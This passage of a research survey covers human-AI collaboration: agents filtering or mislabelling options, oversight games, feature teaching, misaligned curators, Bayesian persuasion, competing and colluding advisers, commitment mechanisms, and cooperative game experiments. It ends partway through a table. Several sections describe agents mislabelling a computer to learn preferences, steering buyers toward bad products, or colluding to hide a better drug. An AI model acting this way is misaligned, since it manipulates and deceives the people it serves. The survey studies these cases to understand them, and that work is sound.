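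Each removal on its own leaves her with less information about which versions are available. But if she knows the agent's rule for removing versions, she can infer from the shortened list which ones work, which she couldn't do from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies instead of single actions, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without this kind of interference. The agent also doesn't need to remove anything if it can send her unlimited messages, because it can tell her which versions work. Emmons and colleagues caution that real messages take time and effort to read and that she may misunderstand them.

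An agent may also interfere to find out what the human wants. Suppose she must choose one of two computers in a cluster to run a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about which company made the processor. Both computers are CPU machines, so if the agent listed them honestly, her choice would reveal only which company she prefers. The agent instead mislabels one as a GPU machine, watches which she picks, and uses what it learns to schedule later jobs for her.

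This is interference even at the level of whole policies. The human could avoid it by using her choice as a code, such as always picking the first computer if she prefers GPUs, but hardly anyone would do that unprompted. A more natural solution is to let her state her preference. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both partners can send each other messages, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the agent never interferes and she can take what she sees at face value. They defend the example by pointing out that an agent with many decisions to make can't ask about each one, but she could tell it in one sentence that she prefers GPU machines, and then she wouldn't have to choose from a false listing.

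Messages don't remove the third incentive, which comes from human error. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command, one worth nothing and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. If the user is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and has the manual, she picks the better setting 73 percent of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9 percent of the time when it is worth 7, for an average value of 3.86. If she has only the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4 and picks it 98 percent of the time, for an average of 3.93. The agent therefore does slightly better by withholding the manual.

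The result depends heavily on how reliably she chooses. At β = 0.1, the manual yields 2.60 and the summary 2.39, because an unreliable reader gains more from being able to tell when the stakes are high. An agent that misjudges β could therefore withhold useful information to help her and instead leave her worse off. Emmons and colleagues attribute the incentive to long manuals being easier to misread, but in the Boltzmann model the length of the text doesn't affect errors, which depend only on the difference in value between the options.

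They also simulated a shopping task in which both partners have useful information. Each of five products has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a product's value is the sum of the two. The human sees one quality of each product, and the agent sees the other for some or all of them. The agent can only hide products, and the human chooses from the rest by the quality she sees.

The trade-off is easiest to calculate if the agent can rate all five products by its own measure and she always picks the visible product that is best by hers. If the agent hides nothing, the chosen product is worth 1.33 on average. If it hides the two or three products that are worst by its own measure, the average rises to 1.42. If it hides four, it has made the choice for her, and the average falls back to 1.33. Sharing all their information would give them 1.48, so hiding products achieves a little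 more than half of the possible gain.

The researchers varied how reliably the human chose in simulations where the agent saw its quality for only two of the five products. When she chose almost at random, the agent did best by hiding four products. The more reliably she chose, the more useful information the agent destroyed by hiding too many. When the agent had no private information, every product it hid lowered the result.

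Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because a human who knows the agent's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, even if she is less certain than she could be. Users of commercial agents rarely know the policy. A traveller whose agent shows her three of forty flights can't tell whether it removed the ones she would dislike or the ones that pay no commission. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

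### When the agent alone knows the danger

In the list of software versions, the human had to choose and the agent could only shape her view. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models a game in which the agent proposes an action and either carries it out or asks the human first. She decides whether to trust the proposal or to examine it and perhaps stop it. Only she knows how much she values each outcome, and only the agent knows how good its proposal is.

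Tong's example is a warehouse robot that is about to take an item from a high shelf at full speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the load may fall into the aisle. The operator on the floor can't see this. To her, the action is worth +430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, and stopping it is worth 0. She believes there is a 30 percent chance of a hazard, so she expects

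0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49

and would let the robot go ahead. If she doesn't regard a question from the robot as evidence of a hazard, she will trust the proposal even when the robot asks. Asking has a cost of 100 and would change nothing, so the robot stays silent and the load falls. Both partners want to avoid the accident, and one of them knows it is likely.

The failure disappears if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. She can then infer from its question that the action is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot doesn't know whether this operator minds accidents that much. It should ask if the chance that she does, multiplied by 840, exceeds the 100 lost by asking, so the chance must be above about 12 percent. In the example the chance is 50 percent, and the pair gains 96 on average compared with never asking. The threshold doesn't depend on how common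 hazards are, because the robot asks only when there is one.

If the robot asked every time, the operator would learn nothing from its questions. But she can still learn from them if it sometimes asks when the action is safe. She should stop the action if she considers a hazard more than about 34 percent likely. Since she starts at 30 percent, a question raises her estimate above that threshold as long as the robot asks in fewer than 84 percent of safe cases. The robot has to be more selective when hazards are rarer. If she started at 10 percent, the limit would be 22 percent of safe cases.

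If the pair repeat the task, the operator can also learn from accidents. In the example, a hazardous attempt drops something 90 percent of the time and a safe one never does, so a single accident proves that the robot's proposal is hazardous. The robot can instead ask even though she will ignore the question this time, to make her more cautious about the next proposal. Tong compares asking only with never asking, and does not work out the best combination of the two approaches. The model also assumes that the robot's proposals stay equally safe or hazardous from round to round, whereas a real robot would have to earn trust in its warnings across many different shelves.

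### Different features of the same situation

Two partners can receive the same inputs and still describe them differently. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies a teacher whose reward depends on features that the learner doesn't have. For example, a driver may see an impatient cyclist where the car has only distances and camera images. The learner imitates the teacher as well as it can using its own features.

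In one example, five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. The teacher's best policy is to walk to the right and then move back and forth between the last two cells, which earns 0.75 per step in the long run. A learner that walks to the left and moves back and forth between the first two cells earns −0.75 per step, but it visits the middle cell just as often as the teacher, so as far as it can tell, it has copied the teacher perfectly.

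The teacher can limit the learner's worst-case loss by demonstrating behavior that earns less. If she moves back and forth between the middle cell and the one to its right, she earns 0.25, and the learner's only other way of matching her earns −0.25. But if the learner is equally likely to go either way, this demonstration and the higher-earning one both yield zero on average. To do better on average, the learner needs to be able to tell left from right.

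Haug and colleagues measure this problem with the *teaching risk*. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features and scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1. The teaching risk is then

ρ = max ⟨w\*, v⟩, over all v that the learner cannot detect, with ‖v‖ ≤ 1

Here w\* is the list of true weights, v is a change in the features, and ⟨w\*, v⟩ is the effect of that change on the reward. ρ is the largest effect that a change of size 1 can have without the learner detecting it. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 1 in the five-cell example.

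Suppose a traveller weights money saved at 0.6 and working days saved at 0.8, in comparable units. Her booking agent learns from trips she has booked herself.

| What the agent observes | Teaching risk |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 1 |
| Money saved | 0.8 |
| Working days saved | 0.6 |
| Only the sum of the two | 0.14 |
| Both features | 0 |

The sum does well because it weights the two features almost as she does. If the agent matches her choices perfectly in the features it observes, its true reward differs from hers by at most ρ times the distance between their behaviour in all features. For example, an agent that observes only money might save as much as she does but lose three more working days over the year. Its true reward is then 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 lower than hers, however many more of her bookings it studies.

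Haug and colleagues therefore let the teacher add features as well as give demonstrations. Their method repeatedly picks the feature that most reduces the teaching risk. If the agent starts with neither feature, the traveller should first teach it to count working days, which lowers the risk to 0.6, because teaching it about money would lower the risk only to 0.8. To choose this way, she has to know her own weights and which features the agent already has. A user who misjudges what her agent can see, like the traveller who thought it had her calendar, may not notice that a feature is missing.

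Researchers later looked for ways to teach robots features without a complete list of them. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) argues that demonstrations are poorly suited to this, because people give them to show how to do a task, not what matters in it. It describes an alternative, the *feature trace*, in which a person guides the robot from a state where a feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach "close to the laptop", for example, someone could move the robot's arm from just above a laptop to the far end of the table. Robots taught this way learned rewards that carried over better to new situations, with far less human effort.

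The survey *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) suggests further kinds of input, including descriptions in words, comparisons between behaviours and where a person is looking. It predicts that teaching features before tasks will need less supervision overall, because tasks can share features. It also proposes building robots around concepts that people already understand, so that people can correct them directly. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) distinguishes such attempts to make two representations more alike from work that only measures their similarity and work that translates both into a shared space.

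Many of these methods started from features a designer defined by hand, or from simple inputs such as positions. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) instead uses people's preferences between behaviours to adjust how a robot represents camera images. The user does not have to name the missing feature, but the robot can learn it this way only if it differs between the behaviours she compares.

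## Formal models of partners who want different things

Giving a booking agent more information about a traveller may not help her if the agent favours flights that earn its operator a commission. But she may benefit from such an agent if it only narrows her options, if she can consult several agents with different interests, or if an agreement changes what the agent stands to gain.

### Shortlists from an agent with other preferences

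Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, study an agent that acts as a *curator*. It ranks all the options and shows the human the top few, and she picks the one that seems best to her. She has a true ranking but can't always recognise it, so she sometimes picks a worse option over a better one. She and the curator are *misaligned* if their true rankings differ.

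In their example, a woman chooses between three routes, which we can call, from best to worst for her, the tunnel, the bridge and the coast road. She confuses the tunnel with the bridge 10 percent of the time but never mistakes the coast road for the best route.

| What the curator shows her | Chance that she takes the tunnel |
|---|---|
| All three routes | 0.9 |
| Tunnel and bridge | 0.9 |
| Tunnel and coast road | 1.0 |
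| Bridge and coast road | 0 |

A curator that shares her ranking doesn't help, because it shows her the tunnel and the bridge, the one pair she finds difficult to compare. A curator that wrongly ranks the coast road above the bridge removes that comparison.

Song and colleagues generalise the example by swapping two options in the curator's ranking. The swap makes the human less likely to end up with the option that moves down and more likely to end up with each of the others, because that option is now less likely to be chosen over them. The swap therefore helps her if both options are among those she values least, and hurts her if it moves her favourite down. If she values only her favourite, the ideal curator puts it first and ranks everything else in reverse order.

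In between, the effect depends on how reliably she chooses. Suppose the tunnel is worth 10 to her, the bridge 9 and the coast road 0. If she is offered the tunnel and the bridge and picks the tunnel 90 percent of the time, she gets 9.9 on average. Replacing the bridge with the coast road raises her average only if she would mistake the coast road for the tunnel less than 1 percent of the time. If she chose at random, the replacement would lower her average from 9.5 to 5. Song and colleagues find that misalignment tends to hurt people who choose very unreliably, and to help fairly reliable people for whom one option is far better than the rest.

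The curator must also know enough to keep her favourite on the list. If it were certain that the tunnel was best for her, it could show her only the tunnel, and she would always take it. The odd shortlist therefore helps mainly when the curator has to show several options, for example because it serves people with different favourites.

The model doesn't require the curator to promise anything or the human to know the curator's ranking. However, it treats that ranking as fixed, so the curator never chooses a list in order to steer her. A booking agent could do this by listing its sponsor's flight next to two obviously worse ones, and she would reliably pick the sponsor's. The effect is the same as in the route example, but here it works against her, and she can't see which flights the agent left out.

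### One shortlist for many people

When one curator serves many people, it can aim for the highest total value or for *uplift*, where every type of person does better with the curator than alone. These aims can conflict. If 99 percent of people share one ranking and the rest have completely different preferences, the curator achieves the highest total by serving the majority, which may leave the minority worse off than with no curator.

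Song and colleagues prove that a curator can always achieve the highest total without randomness. Finding such a curator is NP-hard, although their program took less than three minutes with 20 options and 720 types of people. Uplift, however, sometimes requires randomness. If the list occasionally includes an option that only the minority likes, the minority gains a lot, while most other people ignore it.

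Song and colleagues expect that a little randomness will often be enough, but this depends on how well the minority does alone. Suppose someone in the minority finds her favourite 30 percent of the time without help and always recognises it on a short list. If she values nothing else, she gains only if the curator includes it more than 30 percent of the time. When only favourites have value, a simpler solution is to show everyone's favourite and leave out at least one other option. If the favourites don't all fit on the list, it may be impossible to help everyone.

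The researchers also used about 5,000 people's sushi rankings to simulate a restaurant that chose three of five kinds for its menu. Once the simulated diners knew their own tastes fairly well, making them more accurate reduced the share who benefited from any one menu. At most levels of accuracy, the menu with the highest total value helped considerably fewer people than the alternatives. A menu that followed the most common ranking did fairly well on both total value and the share of people helped. The researchers simulated the diners' errors because the data don't show whether someone with an unusual ranking has unusual tastes or reported their tastes wrongly. The model also assumes that the order of a list doesn't affect people and that the curator knows how common each ranking is.

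### An adviser that profits from the choice

Instead of removing options, an agent can tell the human something about them. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that an agent restricted to revealing true features of a case may remain useful even if its preferences partly differ from the human's. This is a proposal for further work, not a result. An agent that decides what to reveal can still influence the human's decision. *Bayesian persuasion*, a model Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011, shows how much. In this model, an informed adviser commits to a rule for what it will say in each case. The human knows the rule, updates her beliefs correctly and does what is best for her.

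Suppose 30 percent of the products in an online shop are good. A buyer gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one, so she buys only if a product is at least 50 percent likely to be good. The seller's agent can tell which products are good, and its goal is to sell as many products as possible.

| The agent's rule | Share of products she buys | Her average gain per product |
|---|---|---|
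| Say nothing | 0% | 0 |
| Recommend only the good products | 30% | 0.3 |
| Recommend every good product and 3/7 of the bad ones | 60% | 0 |

Under the last rule, the agent recommends all the good products, which are 0.3 of the total, and 3/7 of the bad ones, which are another 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3. A recommended product is therefore good half the time, which is just enough for her to buy it. She knows these odds, so she has no false beliefs. But her gains from the good products cancel out her losses from the bad ones, and she would do equally well without the agent.

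The agent also benefits from its commitment. If it could abandon the rule after seeing the products, it would recommend all of them, and a buyer who understood this would ignore the recommendations and buy nothing. A buyer who instead took every recommendation as proof of quality would lose 0.4 per product on average. The model therefore requires the buyer to know how often the agent recommends bad products, which few sellers would tell her. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), which applies Bayesian persuasion to dialogues without advance commitment, tested artificial listeners. In one version, the instructions to the language model playing the listener explain Bayesian persuasion, describe how it applies to the scenario, and ask the language model to calculate whether accepting is worthwhile, which is help that most shoppers don't have.

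### How much a single adviser can help

In the shop, the buyer makes the right decision for 70 percent of products with or without the agent. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) examines how much better she could do if she had to make several decisions at once. In its model, the state of the world is a string of n bits. The human guesses each bit and scores a point for every correct guess. The agent sees the string, but scores a point whenever the human guesses 1, correct or not. Guessing 1 corresponds to buying a product in the shop.

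Let R₀ be her expected score without the agent, and R the highest expected score she can have when the agent uses a rule that is best for itself. Then

R ≤ (n + R₀)/2 ≤ 1.5 R₀

In other words, the agent can prevent at most half of the mistakes she would make alone. The proof uses a strategy always available to the agent, which is to draw a second string at random from the same distribution and tell her that the true string is one of the two, without saying which. Any bit that is 1 in either string is then at least 50 percent likely to be 1 in the true string, so she can guess 1. This guarantees the agent a certain score. If she guesses 1 more often than there are 1s in the true string, some of her guesses must be wrong, so a minimum score for the agent implies a maximum for her.

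If the bits are independent, she gains nothing, because the agent can apply the shop's rule to each bit separately. It always recommends 1 when the bit is 1, and when the bit is 0 it recommends 1 with probability p/(1 − p), where p < 1/2 is the chance that the bit is 1. For p = 0.3, this probability is 3/7, as in the example. She can gain only if the bits are correlated, and if the correlation is weak, the gain is small at most.

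Yachbes and Tardos give an example with six correlated bits in which her score rises about 26 percent, from 3.1 to 3.9. The agent scores 5, but it would also score 5 if it said nothing, because five of the bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the model lets her guess 1 in a tie. Her gain here therefore depends on the agent choosing to help her when it has no reason to. The bounds also assume that every mistake is equally bad, which is rarely true of purchases or medical treatments.

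### Advisers who compete

A second adviser with a different interest can change the result. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) analyse a human who can talk to several agents, none of which fully shares her goal. The agents all have the same information and simultaneously commit to rules for how they will converse. The human learns these rules, talks to the agents and then chooses an action. The agents don't have to report their beliefs honestly, as partners in an agreement protocol do.

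The main condition is that her utility lies close to a weighted average of the agents' utilities. For every action a and every state of the world y,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_k U_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here u is her utility and U₁ to U_k are the agents' utilities, all between 0 and 1. The weights w₁ to w_k are not negative and add up to 1, and c is a constant.

Suppose two drug companies each offer doctors a diagnostic model. Each model scores a prescription by the patient's benefit, plus 0.2 if the drug is its own company's. With equal weights, the average score is the patient's benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor chooses. Setting c to −0.1 removes the difference, so the condition holds with ε = 0, although neither model is aligned with the doctor. If the doctor can also prescribe no drug, neither model adds a bonus for that choice, and equal weights achieve only ε = 0.05. This error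 remains because averaging cancels the companies' competing preferences over which drug to prescribe, but not their shared preference for selling a drug over selling none.

In equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. The doctor's utility is then at most 2ε lower than it would be with a perfectly aligned model. To see why, suppose one agent switched to the rule that a perfectly aligned model would use. No agent would gain from this switch, so the weighted average of their utilities wouldn't rise. That average follows the doctor's utility to within ε both before and after the switch, so the doctor would gain at most 2ε.

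This argument works only if the switch has the same effect whichever agent makes it. It does if a single aligned model could tell the doctor enough to identify the best treatment. Collina and colleagues also prove the guarantee without this requirement for a doctor who tries all the agents and then uses only the one that serves her best. A hospital that contracts with one supplier after a trial period would be similar.

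However, the agents have to take each other into account. In another example, a judge believes that a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. She gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. A prosecutor wants a conviction and a defence lawyer wants an acquittal, though each gains more if that verdict is correct, and their utilities add up to the judge's. If the prosecutor ignores the defence, he reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer then reveals just enough to get all innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones acquitted. The judge's expected payoff is 5/3, the same as if she had no advice and always convicted, whereas correct verdicts would give her 2. A prosecutor who knew about the defence would not stay silent, because revealing the truth would raise his payoff from 2/3 to 4/3.

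### What competition requires

Some evidence suggests that a mix of models can come closer to a person's values than any single model. Collina and colleagues wrote 100 versions of a prompt that asked a language model to rate films as an average viewer would. The weighted average of the resulting ratings that best matched real viewers' ratings had a mean squared error about 71 percent lower than that of the best single version. A plain average did worse than the best single version, so the weights matter. The human doesn't have to know them, because the theorem only requires that suitable weights exist. But ε is the largest error over all actions and states, which can be high even when the average error is low.

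Competing models might also satisfy the condition if their developers all aim at the user's goal and miss it in independent, random ways. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many models would be enough. With ten actions, ten states and ε = 0.1, it takes 415 models to be 95 percent sure that the condition holds. This estimate is cautious, but far exceeds the number of leading developers. Developers who use similar data and methods may also make the same errors, which adding models wouldn't average out.

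The theory also requires a lot of the human. She has to know every agent's rule, start from correct probabilities and draw the right conclusions from several conversations. The agents have to reach an equilibrium that is hard to compute even in simpler games. Choosing one agent after a trial is easier, since she only has to compare how well she does with each. She can do this only if she eventually finds out whether the advice was good, but a patient's recovery rarely shows whether another drug would have worked better.

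*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the analysis to many users with different goals. It finds that if the agents can adapt to each user, competition pushes them to reveal everything they know. Song and colleagues warn that a more personalized shortlist can hurt users who don't know their own preferences well. The two results are compatible because the first assumes that users choose correctly once they have the facts.

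Collina and colleagues consider only agents that change their rules one at a time, so their guarantee doesn't cover collusion. If the condition holds exactly, the agents can't all gain by agreeing to mislead her, because an outcome better for every agent would raise their weighted average utility, and thus her own utility, above its maximum. Payments between the agents remove this protection. Suppose hiding the better drug earns one company \$3 million and costs its rival \$1 million. With weights of 1/4 and 3/4, the gain and loss cancel and the condition holds. But the first company can pay the second \$2 million to stay silent, leaving each \$1 million better off. Gentzkow and Kamenica, whose earlier work Yachbes and Tardos discuss, identified conditions under which competing advisers reveal at least as much as colluding ones.

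Collina and colleagues defend the assumption of commitment by pointing out that developers fix a model's weights before they release it. They add that the assumption will fit less well as agents start to remember and adapt between conversations. It already fits imperfectly, because an operator can change a model's instructions without retraining it. In the experiments with sponsored flights, these instructions named the sponsors.

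### Contracts and mutual commitments

A human can also try to change what the agent gains instead of relying on competition. Suppose a booking agent earns a \$60 commission for selling a flight that is \$100 worse for the traveller than another. She could offer the agent \$70 to book the better flight, which would leave it \$10 better off and her \$30 better off. If the commission were \$150, no such contract would benefit both of them. She also has to know about the commission and be able to check which flight was better, and the airline could respond by secretly paying more.

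*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) develops a mechanism without payments for games like the prisoner's dilemma, in which both partners would gain from cooperation but each has a reason to leave the work to the other. For example, a worker and a robot from different companies may both need a warehouse aisle that is full of crates. The table shows how many minutes the worker and the robot lose, in that order, using the paper's payoffs.

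| | Robot helps to clear the aisle | Robot doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Worker helps | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Worker doesn't help | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

The worker and the robot each lose less time by not helping, whatever the other does. So neither helps, and each loses two minutes instead of the one they would have lost if both had helped. Promising to help doesn't change this if neither has a reason to keep the promise. If only the worker makes a binding commitment to help, the robot can still save time by leaving the job to her.

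A *Markov commitment game* adds two stages before each action. In the first, each partner proposes its own action. In the second, both see the proposals and decide whether to commit to them. If both commit, the environment makes them carry out the proposals. If either refuses, both are free to act as they like.

If both propose to help, each loses one minute by committing and two by refusing, so both have a reason to commit. If only the worker proposes to help, she would lose three minutes by committing and two by refusing, so she refuses and the robot gains nothing from its selfish proposal. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of this game and is better for both than neither helping.

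That worse alternative is also an equilibrium, because a partner who expects the other to refuse gains nothing by committing. Zhu and colleagues try to steer learning agents away from it by adding a training penalty for proposals that would leave any partner worse off than acting freely. In their prisoner's dilemma tests, agents with the commitment mechanism learned to cooperate, but agents trained independently did not, nor did agents that could agree on payments but had no specially designed contracts to choose from.

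Some agreements have to cover more than one round. In another game, one partner can give up 1 so that the other gains 2. No single-round deal benefits both, but if they commit to taking turns, each gains 1 over two rounds. Artificial agents learned to take turns when they could commit to several steps at once. None of these experiments included people.

Earlier designs let a player commit to cooperating if the other made the same commitment, but this could require players to reveal their strategies or even their source code. The mechanism of Zhu and colleagues requires players to reveal only what they propose to do now, which a person can do. But each partner still has to judge what the joint plan is worth to them. A driver who overestimates the risk of accidents might refuse an agreement that would benefit her, and a buyer who trusts a seller's claims might accept one that harms her.

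Enforcement is also harder with people. A warehouse operator could program the robot to finish the job, but the worker can still walk away. If the robot has to help, she saves one minute by leaving. A penalty worth more than a minute to her would keep her there, provided that someone notices when she leaves.

The mechanism gives a vote only to the parties to an agreement. Two drug companies' models could use it to commit to hiding the better treatment and making a payment to share the profit, and the doctor would have no chance to refuse. Competition therefore protects her less if the agents she consults can make binding agreements with each other.

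## Games in which trained agents play with people

Researchers have tested many of the formal models only in simulation or not at all. Games are a practical way to test trained agents with people because the rules fix what each partner can see and do, and the score gives the pair a known payoff. If researchers randomly assign people to play the same game with different agents, or have each person play with several agents in random order, they can attribute differences in scores to the agents. But a game also defines a good outcome in advance, while a traveller and her booking agent may have to work out what a good outcome is.

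### Conventions that people do not share

Game-playing agents often learn by *self-play*, in which an agent plays many games with copies of itself and keeps the behaviour that scores well. Self-play has produced agents that beat experts at Go. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that it works in Go because the players are opponents. In one of their examples, an agent that expects a payoff of 3 against a perfect opponent gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In a cooperative version, the agent expects 8 with a perfect partner but gets 1 when the human makes a mistake.

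An agent that makes no mistakes can still be a poor partner, because there are often many equally good ways to coordinate and self-play settles on one arbitrarily. Suppose a hint names one of five colours, and each colour should trigger a different one of five responses. There are 120 ways to match colours to responses, and any of them works perfectly if both partners use it. A partner who picked one at random would respond correctly to one hint in five on average.

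Something similar happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned to say "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which a human teammate would have no reason to guess. Learning agents have the same trouble with each other, and in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when they played together.

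### Practising with a model of the human

Carroll and colleagues tested whether agents that practise with a model of human play do better with people. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The game had five kitchens, including one where the cooks easily collide and one where neither can serve a soup without the other's help.

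The researchers recorded 12 to 17 usable games between people in each kitchen. They used half of the recordings to train a simple model that predicts a person's next action, and then trained one agent to play with this model. Other agents learned by self-play or by playing with a population of similar agents. The researchers used the other half of the recordings to train a second model of human play for testing. Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but when partnered with the second model they struggled to do as well as an agent that only imitated people.

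Sixty people recruited online then each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. Those whose agent had practised with the human model scored significantly higher than those with a self-play agent (p = 0.01) or a population-trained one (p < 0.01). Their agent did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two.

The self-play agents had rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the upper one and waited beside it while the human filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually expected everyone to move in one direction and kept colliding with the human until the human gave way. People learned to work around these habits, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is why the difference between agents was smaller with people than in simulation. The agent trained with the human model could not learn to use people's ability to adapt,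 because the model never adapted to its partner.

An inaccurate human model can also do harm. In simulation, a planning agent did well with an exact model of its partner but got stuck in loops when the model was slightly different. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) later compared the recorded games with games played by such models. Real pairs divided the cooking and serving in more ways than the models did, so a good score with a human model doesn't guarantee a good score with people.

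### Practising with many different partners

Training with a model of human play might help simply because the model is erratic and exposes the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because agents they had trained in a population also did badly with people. But all the agents in that population had the same network architecture and trained together, so they may not have differed much.

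*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) used a more varied population of training partners. Its method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains several self-play agents from different random starting points and saves copies of each at several stages of training. A final agent then learns to play well with all of them. Partners from separate runs follow different conventions, and the early copies are less skilled. The final agent trains without human data, yet people strongly preferred it to every alternative in the study. Much of the benefit of training with a model of human play may therefore come from the variety it adds rather than from how closely it resembles people.

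Later work looked for better kinds of variety in training partners. *A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) varies the partners' playing style as well as their skill. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) replaces the fixed population with a generative model of partner strategies, which can also learn from small amounts of human data. In *CooT* (2025), part of the learning happens during the game, as the agent adapts to a new partner based on their play so far.

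People judge a partner on more than coordination. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 paid participants played Overcooked with four agents. A smaller group of eight also played with a human expert who had practised adapting to different styles. These eight rated the expert highly and mentioned their fast reflexes, which have little to do with understanding a partner.

### Scores and preferences in Hanabi

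People who played with Strouse and colleagues' agent, which was designed to work with strangers, liked it, but players in Hanabi were less positive about a similar agent. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared a learned agent, trained to play well with unfamiliar teammates, with a bot that followed hand-written rules. Participants played a series of games with each, without knowing which was which. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but participants generally viewed the learned agent negatively. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, players found it unpredictable and untrustworthy even when the team scored well.

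Neither kind of agent had reached the level of a good human partner. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that the best average score for a rule-based agent playing Hanabi with people was 15 out of 25, compared with 17 for pairs of people on an online Hanabi site.

Research from 2025 and 2026 treats people's opinion of an agent as a separate outcome to measure and predict. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) tested publicly available Hanabi agents in games with each other, then tested a selection of them in games with 241 people. Measures from the games without people, such as how varied an agent's actions were and how well it played with other agents, predicted people's preferences better than the human–agent team's score did. If this holds for new agents, developers could screen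 out unpopular ones before recruiting participants.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires that measure how cooperative a partner seems, using data from 409 people in three studies. In one study, 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent. The learned agent had practised with the rule-based agent, whose rules came from human play, so it did not have to invent all its conventions by playing with a copy of itself.

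### Building a house from a plan the agent cannot see

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistance game in which only the human knows the goal, unlike Overcooked and Hanabi, where both partners know it. The human and the agent build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a game in which players place and break blocks. The human sees the plan as a transparent blueprint, while the agent sees only the blocks and what the human does with them. They can't exchange messages. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier assistance games.

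Each block that a partner places or breaks earns the pair +1 if it brings the building closer to the plan and −1 if it takes the building further from it. If the agent is 60 percent sure that a block belongs somewhere, placing it is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, but it loses a point four times out of ten. The pair's reward is also noisy because it depends on what the human does. PPO, a standard method that learns directly from reward, could not find a useful strategy from such a noisy signal. Early in training, most of the agent's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

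The researchers tried rewarding the agent only for the blocks it placed. This helped slightly, but they warn that it could give the agent a reason to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself. The best version of PPO built only 7 percent of the house.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible futures. AlphaZero can calculate the result of each move it considers. An assistant can't, because it knows neither the human's next action nor which blocks are correct. Its network therefore estimates four things from the history of the game:

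- which of the agent's actions look promising
- how much reward is still to come
- how likely each material is at each position in the finished house
- what the human will do next

In the search, the agent tries out an action and draws a human action from the network's predictions. It then estimates the reward by averaging over the possible plans:

estimated reward = Σ p(θ | h) × R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

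Here θ is a possible plan, and p(θ | h) is its estimated probability given the history h, which includes the actions just tried. R is the reward those actions would earn in state s if θ were the real plan. The search repeats this calculation for many action sequences and favours the ones that do best. The network is trained to predict the real plans and the human's real actions.

The first tests used a simulated human that imitated recorded players, in 1,000 games with unfamiliar houses.

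| Builders | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human | Share of house built by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated human alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| With the best PPO agent | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The agent did equally well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so the search seems to matter mainly for learning. In a separate test, a version of the network without memory contributed nothing to the house, because much of the evidence about the plan comes from what the human did earlier.

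### Which simulated human to practise with

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two learned to build the house efficiently. Three learned to imitate five real people from recordings of them building alone, with a human assistant, or both. The last three used a method called piKL, which adds planning to an imitation model. piKL searches for rewarding actions but stays close to what a person would probably do.

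The table shows the best model of each data-based kind. Prediction error is cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gave a higher probability to what real people did.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient builder (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
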